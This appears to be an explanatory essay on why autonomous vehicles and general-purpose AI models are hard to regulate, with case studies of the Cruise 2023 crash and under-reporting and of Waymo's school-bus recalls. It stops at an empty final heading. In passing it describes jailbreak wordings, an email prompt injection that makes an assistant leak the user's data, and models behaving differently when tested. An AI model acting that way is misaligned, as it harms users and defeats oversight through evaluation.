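# Why autonomous systems and large AI models are hard to regulate, and what governments have tried

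## What makes these systems different from other regulated products

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars and some weapons are examples. A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, from drafting contracts to writing code, in many different products. An AI agent, which is a general-purpose model given tools and a goal, belongs to both categories because it takes many steps on its own. Governments began to write rules for driverless cars in the 2010s and for general-purpose models in the 2020s. In both fields, they started from methods they already used for cars, drugs, aircraft and electrical goods.

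Those methods follow a common sequence. A regulator or standards body specifies safe behaviour, such as the distance within which a car's brakes must stop it. The maker or a laboratory tests a sample, and an authorised person or body certifies the design. Every unit made to that design then counts as identical to the one that passed. If a unit fails, investigators trace the failure to a cause, such as a cracked weld or a careless driver. A court or agency assigns blame to whoever controlled that cause, and the maker recalls any units that share the defect.

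Seven properties of autonomous systems and general-purpose models upset this sequence:

- Generality of use upsets specification, because nobody can write down safe behaviour for a product without a settled purpose. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, imagine a model that relays restaurant orders to the kitchen and then starts answering customers' questions about life-threatening allergens.
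- Unpredictable behaviour upsets testing on a sample. Years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, an example that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give in *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- Change after approval upsets certification. A customer who fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data, can add abilities that the developer never tested.
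- Opacity upsets the tracing of faults. An image classifier may get its answers right by reading the timestamp on each picture, and no line of its code shows this.
- Autonomy upsets the assignment of blame. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, there was no driver to question.
- Scale upsets the timing of a recall. One driver's bad habit endangers the people near one car, whereas a fault in driving software reaches the whole fleet with the next update.
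- Easy copying can make a recall impossible. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights (the trained parameters) of its model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

A manufacturer can also use the same update channel that spreads a fault to repair every car overnight, which is faster than any recall of brake parts.

### Capabilities, safeguards and copies

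Anderljung and colleagues identified three main problems in regulating frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They focused on models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

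"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" describes one difficulty as the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), but particular abilities have appeared quite suddenly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. The paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real. Even if they are not, developers can still miss capabilities because they cannot test every task that a general-purpose model might perform. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, such as asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine or a calculator.

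The deployment safety problem concerns known dangers. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading the user's inbox sends the user's data to the attacker. Better training reduces these failures, but it cannot change the fact that the same output may be useful or harmful depending on who asked for it. A model cannot distinguish copywriting for a company from copywriting for a propagandist, so a filter strict enough to stop the propagandist will often stop the company too.

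AI models can also proliferate. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. A model can spread when its developer publishes it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Thieves can also steal a model, even before release, and others can reproduce it. Stanford researchers, for example, spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on a sample of outputs from another OpenAI model. The paper acknowledges that its examples of proliferation are not necessarily typical. Some are benign, such as an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting protein structures, which took about two years.

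Each problem makes the others worse. A developer cannot guard against a capability it has missed, and discovering that capability after the model's weights are in circulation is too late. The paper's main conclusion is therefore that rules must cover a model's development as well as its use.

### Opacity and blame

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Companies and states keep some algorithms secret on purpose. Others are open to inspection, but most people lack the expertise to read them. The third kind comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which it becomes useful. Burrell was writing about spam filters, credit scoring and search engines, but the distinction matters just as much for newer systems because each kind needs a different remedy. A statute can force a company to hand over its documents, and an agency can hire engineers,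 but neither measure is enough when the developer's own engineers cannot explain what the system did.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the technical reason these systems differ from other regulated products. Older expert systems stored their knowledge as written rules, such as rules for diagnosing a faulty motor, which a person could read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, so an examiner has to infer its contents by feeding it test cases and watching the output. Researchers have since learned to read parts of such networks. After an accident, investigators can also often use the stored software and sensor log to replay the event, whereas with a human driver they have to rely on questioning.

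That paper is mainly about blame. Matthias starts from the ordinary view that it is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act otherwise. For most machines, the operating manual divides responsibility on this basis. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the result. A householder is to blame if a candle burns down the house in normal use, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

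A machine that keeps learning while in use does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross, uses those records to choose its route, and falls into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the route was based on data the vehicle gathered after landing. In another example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. Its maker could prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but could not have foreseen this particular wait. Systems that learn by trial and error must make errors, so an error is not a defect in the usual sense. The result is a responsibility gap, in which no one had the control or foresight that blame for the harm normally requires.

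The responsibility gap is widest in criminal law and negligence, where courts ask what somebody knew or should have known. It is much narrower where the only question is who should pay. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxation and insurance, and that a maker may still be at fault for selling lifts without a proper warning. His examples also depend on machines that learn during operation, while many of today's models keep fixed parameters between updates. Developers of those models lack foresight more than control, and a developer who knows in general that its product will sometimes fail has a weaker excuse than the programmer of the Mars vehicle.

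Liability can also be hard to assign because many parties may have had some control over the system. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which one company builds a model, another adapts it, a third puts it into an application and a deployer offers it to the public. Product liability law can handle long chains when the parts remain distinct. The maker of a component is usually liable only if the component was defective or if the maker substantially helped integrate it into the larger product. But fine-tuning changes the component itself, so nobody can later separate the contributions to see which one caused the harm. Wang and colleagues expect costly litigation.

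### What a clean test record proves

Testing remains the natural answer to a system nobody can fully explain, and simple arithmetic shows how much testing a given claim needs. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p must choose n large enough that a system failing at rate p would pass all n trials at most 5% of the time. That means (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n must be at least roughly 3/p.

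To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995, to be exact). If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700. For a failure rate of 1 in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. A system that passes may still cause a great deal of harm. A service that people use a million times a day could fail almost a thousand times daily and stay within the limit of 1 in 1,000.

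A statistical bound on a system's failure rate applies only to the version that was tested. After an update, the developer may have good engineering reasons to think the change was harmless, but the case for safety then rests on those reasons rather than on the trial results. A company that can run 1,000 trials a month and updates its software every month can never show that any version's failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, even if it goes years without a failure.

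Test results also may not hold when conditions change. Suppose a car passes its 3,000 trials in dry weather and then spends 1% of its working life in snow. The test puts no limit on the failure rate in snow. In the worst case, the car fails every time it snows, and its overall failure rate rises to about 11 in 1,000, eleven times the certified rate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic. The tool did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

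It is hard even to define what counts as a trial for a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues note that a system built for one task has a known range of inputs and a known right answer, so evaluators can draw a fair sample. A model that accepts any request has no such range. Some users will also search for inputs that make it fail, and no random sample represents those. Anderljung and colleagues add that machine-learning systems sometimes behave differently in testing and in use, and in that case even a very long clean test record is weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

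### The regulator's tools

Regulators have five main tools for dealing with these systems, and each depends on conditions that the seven properties can remove.

| Tool | How it works | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | An authority tests or licenses the product before anyone uses it | Someone can define a pass in advance, and the product in use stays the one that passed |
| Management duties | The law obliges a company to find, reduce and record its own risks, and auditors check | The company knows more than the regulator and has reason to act on it, and auditors can tell a working procedure from a paper one |
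| Disclosure | The company publishes test results, or tells people that they are dealing with AI | Good measures exist, and readers can understand and use them |
| Incident reporting | The company tells an authority about serious incidents, which each law defines in its own way | Someone notices the event and reports it honestly, and early harms are small enough to learn from |
| Liability | Those responsible for harm pay for it, or face punishment, afterwards | The injured party can prove the cause and find the right defendant, and payment can make up for the harm |

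Coglianese and Crum, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, argue for management duties wherever one model has many uses, largely by ruling out the alternatives. A regulator cannot prescribe how to build a model, because it would have to foresee uses that even the developer does not expect. It can set performance standards for a narrow application, such as checking legal citations, but these work less well as soon as the model's purpose widens. Companies can learn to score well on a published test without reducing the underlying danger, and consumers struggle to read the technical documents that developers publish about their models. Liability has the advantage of not requiring the regulator to make forecasts, but it applies only after the harm is done, and courts that ask what a "reasonable person" could have foreseen will have trouble with a machine that solves problems in ways no person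 would.

The remaining option is to require companies to anticipate the risks themselves. Under such a law, a developer must draw up a plan for identifying risks, adopt procedures such as independent testing, record what it changes, and repeat the process as new uses appear. Outside auditors or officials inspect the plan and how the company carries it out. Food processors and chemical plants already work under similar rules, for much the same reason. No two plants are alike, and the people who run them know them best. This kind of duty also handles updates better than a certificate does, because it applies to the company and continues when the product changes.

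Coglianese and Crum argue that firms are better placed than regulators to understand the risks, assuming the firms have the right incentives. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that they do not, because AI companies compete on performance and do not bear the harms that are spread across society. Internal audits are one partial remedy. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team that examines the company's risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior executives, as is common in banking. Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture the team, that the extra checks slow work down, and that the team's success depends on whether individual auditors recognise bad practices. Anderljung and colleagues did not think self-regulation would suffice. They wanted reporting duties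 that let officials see what developers are building, and an authority that could punish violations or license the release, and perhaps the development, of frontier models.

### New law or existing law

Many people who study regulation doubt that any of this is new. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. An airliner has more interacting parts than any one engineer understands, and stock markets have crashed for reasons that experts still dispute. Regulators manage these things with clinical trials, crash investigations and trading halts, without waiting for a full explanation. On this view, a hiring algorithm that discriminates breaks the same law as a manager who does. Wang and colleagues note that regulators had been applying existing rules to automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT appeared.

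Kapoor and Narayanan made the fullest recent case for ordinary policymaking in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were answering journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects have so far looked normal but thinks its dangers do not. Thompson argues that capabilities emerge that developers did not know about, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such bans restrict toolmakers for what criminals might do, and would not keep the technology contained. Nuclear weapons can be controlled because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They would rather use those months to build resilience, society's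 capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, by better defending hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs money, legislation and cooperation between agencies.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described AI as a transformative technology and institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform. They criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. *Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay in the Network Law Review, starts from a similar position but is more pessimistic. It does not treat AI as unique, since it places it in a class with the internet and global warming, but it argues that conventional regulation cannot contain anything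 in that class. That seems too strong, because governments do regulate parts of the internet, imperfectly, by regulating the companies and people who use it.

Supporters of new laws reply that existing laws apply to particular uses, and that some of the worst dangers arise outside any regulated use. No regulator oversees a criminal who has a copy of a model, as one would a hospital or bank, and the police get involved long after the developer has made its choices. Kolt found that the American and European proposals of the time dealt poorly with general-purpose systems, with the spread of models to people who would misuse them, and with damage to institutions as opposed to individuals. Drawing on public health and financial regulation, Kolt recommends anticipating large harms, trying several unrelated measures at once, and giving the worst outcomes more weight than a standard cost-benefit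 analysis would. On this argument, aircraft and drugs are poor precedents for leaving the law as it is, since each has its own statutes and a specialised agency that checks the product before the public uses it.

The two camps are closest on driverless cars, where road and vehicle agencies already exist and the question is what powers to add. They disagree most about rules for the model itself, such as a compute threshold, which imposes legal duties above a set amount of training compute. Wang and colleagues generally prefer to regulate uses and their effects, but would allow such rules on three conditions: regulating by use is demonstrably impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harm. The camps mostly disagree about the second condition. A catastrophe that has never happened has no failure rate to estimate, so people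 who accept the condition can still disagree about whether a particular danger meets it.

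## The Cruise robotaxi collision of October 2023

Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), began offering rides in driverless cars in 2021. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The company answered to three regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may use the state's roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission oversees the companies that carry passengers in them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, investigates defects and oversees recalls but does not license cars before sale.

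Cruise commissioned and published the two fullest accounts of the case (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash using data Cruise supplied, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's.

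### The collision

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, facing south to cross Market Street. When the light turned green, both entered the intersection. A pedestrian stepped into the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the Cruise car's cameras and sensors.

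| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car touched the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian and carries her on its bonnet and roof |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
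| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | The software registers that one rear wheel is out of step with the others and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest |

A human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and at this speed the car needed just over a second more to stop. Even a driver who reacted to the Nissan hitting her would not have stopped in time. Once she landed in the car's lane, the software could have avoided her only by braking immediately. Braking slightly later would have reduced the force of the impact, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

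The second movement is harder to excuse. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known the car had struck something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### What the software misjudged

The Cruise car's software tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately until the Nissan hit her. It had checked whether either would enter the car's path, but its planning did not allow for the two colliding with each other. After that collision, it recognised her only intermittently. It braked when it detected something ahead that it could not identify.

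The decisive error came after the impact, when Cruise's software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software chose its response partly by estimating which side of the car had been hit. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, whereas a side impact allowed the car to pull over first. To locate the impact, the software used the positions of nearby objects recorded just before contact by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in the lidar's view, so the software placed her beside the car.

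The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end. Its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car to find another. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a live lane, which may cause another crash. California requires a driverless car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state it enters when its driving system fails. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software had no reliable way to check that. Quinn Emanuel reported that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have kept looking for a place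 to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block.

Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed. The recorded data let its engineers trace the failure in detail, so opacity was a smaller obstacle than it is with a large language model. But the failure was hard to foresee. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and the whole sequence was certainly rare. Cruise said it was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. By the rule for clean test records, even that many miles without such an injury would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 1.7 million miles.

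The car's second movement is harder to excuse as a rare event than the first impact. A person may end up on the ground near a car after many kinds of collision, and a test team can stage that with a dummy on a closed track. On 3 October, Cruise's safety engineers asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a fix to help its cars detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond the area immediately around them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet.

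### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise contacted the DMV and the utilities commission at about 12:45 a.m., before its managers knew about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, an engineering director, wrote in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. By 6:28 a.m., employees had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the day's briefings began, according to Quinn Emanuel.

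Cruise planned to play the video to officials and wait for questions. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". At the 10:30 a.m. briefing, the video kept freezing over Wood's home internet connection. He paused it at one point to answer questions and did not restart it, and the Cruise team did not mention the dragging.

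NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later Cruise filed the written report that federal rules required within a day of a crash. The form called for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account ended with the impact. A paralegal drafted the report, and a deputy general counsel was among those responsible for approving it. Cruise repeated the account in the report due after ten days and stated that there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

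Accounts differ on how much of the video Cruise showed the DMV at the 11:30 a.m. briefing. The department maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled playing the full video, though one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of Wood's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Both sides agree that Cruise did not point out the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise had not filed a written description of the crash with the department because it read the DMV's collision form as applying only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

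A Cruise employee phoned the utilities commission at about 12:30 p.m. The employee remembers offering to show the video, but the commission's analyst swore that the employee made no such offer. Cruise sent the video on 19 October, the deadline for answering the commission's questions, with a written reply that said the car had pulled over but left out that it had dragged the pedestrian.

Later on 3 October, Cruise briefed the city's transport, police and fire departments, and this time the video played properly. Officials asked to see it again as many as half a dozen times. When they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had never seen the full video and also noticed at once that the car moved again. Anyone who watched the full video could learn this, the most important fact about the crash, but state and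 federal regulators depended on Cruise to show it to them.

### Suspension, recall and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because the car's behaviour suggested that the fleet could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise's silence had kept the department from assessing that risk in time. The company could still test cars with a safety driver on board. Within days it paused driverless operations everywhere, and on 2 November it filed a recall covering the driving software in 950 vehicles. By then Cruise had written an update that would have kept the car still after the collision on 2 October. The fleet had kept using the old collision response during the three weeks before the suspension.

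Financial penalties took longer. In June 2024 the utilities commission approved a $112,500 settlement with Cruise, which had first offered $75,000. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office announced a $500,000 criminal fine in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the terms.

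The criminal case also weakens one of Quinn Emanuel's main findings, that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The law firm had blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size, and losing the permit hurt it far more. Axios, in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), reported that Vogt had resigned and that Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the remaining work into its own driver-assistance programme.

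### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order required the federal reports that Cruise got wrong. The agency first issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. It applies to the carmakers, driving-software makers and driverless-fleet operators that it names. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time while the driver stays fully engaged.

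NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April of that year. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadline depends on the harm:

- Within five days of learning of it, a company must report any crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car, or an airbag inflates. For automated driving systems, a crash after which any vehicle needs towing also counts.
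- By the 15th of the following month, it must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Cheaper damage counts too if the company's vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved.

A press report or an unverified complaint is enough to trigger the reporting deadline. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

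The version in force in 2023 required a first report within one day and an update on the tenth. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, judged that the 2025 amendment significantly eased some duties but kept the order's basic structure, after speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. The new five-day deadline probably allows enough time for a more accurate first account, but it also means that a dangerous fault in software shared by a whole fleet can stay on the road longer before NHTSA hears of it. Neither deadline would have prevented Cruise's omission, since the company knew about the dragging before it filed its first report.

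The order helps NHTSA find crashes worth investigating, which is its stated purpose. It cannot show whether one fleet is safer than another, because it collects crashes and leaves out the distance driven. A crash rate needs both:

crashes per million miles = (number of crashes ÷ miles driven) × 1,000,000

Federal crash counts alone don't show which company has the lower crash rate. If one company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports five in 1 million, the first has four times as many crashes but a lower rate, at two per million miles against five. The counts have also been unreliable. NHTSA acknowledges that companies reporting under earlier versions of its crash-reporting order sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa.

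Knowing the mileage would still leave the injury rate uncertain. If pedestrian injuries occur independently at a constant rate, one injury in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. Total mileage also doesn't distinguish driving in a crowded city centre from driving on a quiet suburban road. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, which bound no other company, partly addressed both problems. It required Cruise to report its vehicles and miles by postal code every 90 days, along with software updates and known traffic violations.

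### The case against heavier reporting

The industry has a reasonable complaint about how people use crash reports. Early news coverage and the fire department's first statement blamed Cruise for the October crash and left out the Nissan. Raw crash counts can similarly hurt the company that drives the most. When NHTSA opened an investigation in mid-October, Cruise's prepared talking points described such inquiries as punitive and harmful to a young industry's reputation. NHTSA's leadership has since accepted part of this argument. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the 2025 changes would let manufacturers develop faster and spend less time on "unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

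These reasons justify dropping duplicate forms and reports of trivial damage, but not withholding mileage. Companies already log mileage, and reporting it would protect a large, careful fleet from the unfair comparison the industry fears. Crash reports also miss some of what regulators need. Two of the four incidents that prompted NHTSA's investigation of Cruise had appeared only on social media.

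More reporting would still leave regulators relying on the company's own account. Under the current order, a company can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of the written narrative from the public as confidential business information, and Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative. Fines for false reports deter a company only if someone can find out that the reports are false. California has since rewritten its rules for driverless cars, and Britain has made it a crime to give false or misleading safety information about them. A more direct remedy would be to give regulators the recording and sensor log automatically after any serious crash, before the company decides what to tell them.

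## Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in 15 US metropolitan areas. In the autumn of 2025 its cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. State laws require drivers to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a folding sign on the driver's side. None of the cars hit a child. Waymo found a fault in its software, updated the whole fleet and filed a recall, but most of the incidents that NHTSA later counted happened after the update. Unlike Cruise, which had hidden the worst part of its crash from regulators, Waymo described its fault in detail, but regulators had difficulty checking whether the repair had worked.

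### The violations in Atlanta and Austin

An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 prompted the federal investigation, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Video showed a Waymo going around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October.

Austin's school district recorded more violations than Atlanta's schools, which recorded six. In November the Austin district reported 19, five of which happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about software updates. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* describes one car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district's lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it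 could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

No complete public count exists. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault between late September and mid-November 2025. NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin in its summary but withholds the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) pointed out.

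### How an update created the fault

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which companies declare a defect. Its software is designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no known problems with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

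The fault was in all 3,067 Waymo cars with the August software. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company sent every car an update between 5 and 17 November.

A fleet can also fail all at once when no single car has a serious fault. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee before going ahead. So many cars sent requests at once that some blocked junctions while waiting for an answer, and Waymo suspended the service that evening. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and it promised an update that would give them information about power cuts. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution for one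 car, but no test of a single car would have revealed that hundreds of cars could send more requests than the staff could handle.

### Recall law and remote updates

Congress wrote the recall law in 1966 with mechanical parts in mind. A company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA, notify owners and dealers, and repair the vehicles for free. NHTSA then tracks how many vehicles the company has repaired, because many owners never bring theirs in.

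Waymo's recall did not fit this procedure well. The company wrote "N/A" for the part number and gave the dates of two software releases as the production dates. It had no dealers or other owners to notify because it owns all the cars. It had finished the repair on 17 November, two weeks before its safety board decided on a recall and more than three weeks before it filed the report on 10 December.

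The recall therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put the fault, its cause and the remedy on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific promise to check. The agency can also use a recall to press for a lasting repair. In 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could drive into standing water, and it limited driving in bad weather as an interim remedy. NHTSA recorded that step and told the company to file a description of the permanent remedy.

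The share of vehicles repaired is a poor measure of safety when the repair is a software update. A mechanic who replaces a cracked part can usually see that the crack is gone. Few ordinary recalls ever reach 100%, and Waymo's did so in 12 days, but this showed only that every car was running the new code.

### The violations after the fix

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside approached a school bus that was loading students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No",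 and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

The recall remedy was meant to keep the software from moving off to clear the way for a bus. In this incident, the car had stopped, and a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. A recall of driving software does not cover the training or workload of remote staff, although the car could not have passed the bus in this way without them. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the similar ones in Austin.

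On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query can lead to a demand for another recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a Waymo that struck a child in January near a school in Santa Monica, California.

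### How to tell that a fix holds

Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but the citation record doesn't show how many stopped school buses the cars met. By the rule for clean test records, 300 encounters in a row without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than 1 in 100 stopped buses. The cars met few stopped buses in some of the months since March because schools close for the summer. A violation also leads to a citation only if somebody records it and follows it up.

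Waymo's cars record what their sensors detect, so the company should be able to count these encounters, and NHTSA could require it to. The agency could also ask Waymo to test the new software by replaying recorded encounters that had gone wrong. Replay would not test the remote staff. Waymo would also have to repeat the test for every release, because the August 2025 update exposed a problem in a feature that had seemed to work.

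Waymo has also had trouble fixing how its cars handle freeway construction zones. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began to resume it on 25 June, and finished updating 3,871 cars four days later. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were in 11 more closed-lane incidents, three of them on the last day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars without a permanent remedy and was keeping them off freeways in the meantime. The other recall that day was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, for which Waymo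 had already sent out an update.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, but the incidents came in clusters, which affects any statistical test of a repair. The rule for clean records assumes independent trials, and seven cars that run the same software and meet the same cones are closer to one trial than to seven.

### The safety record

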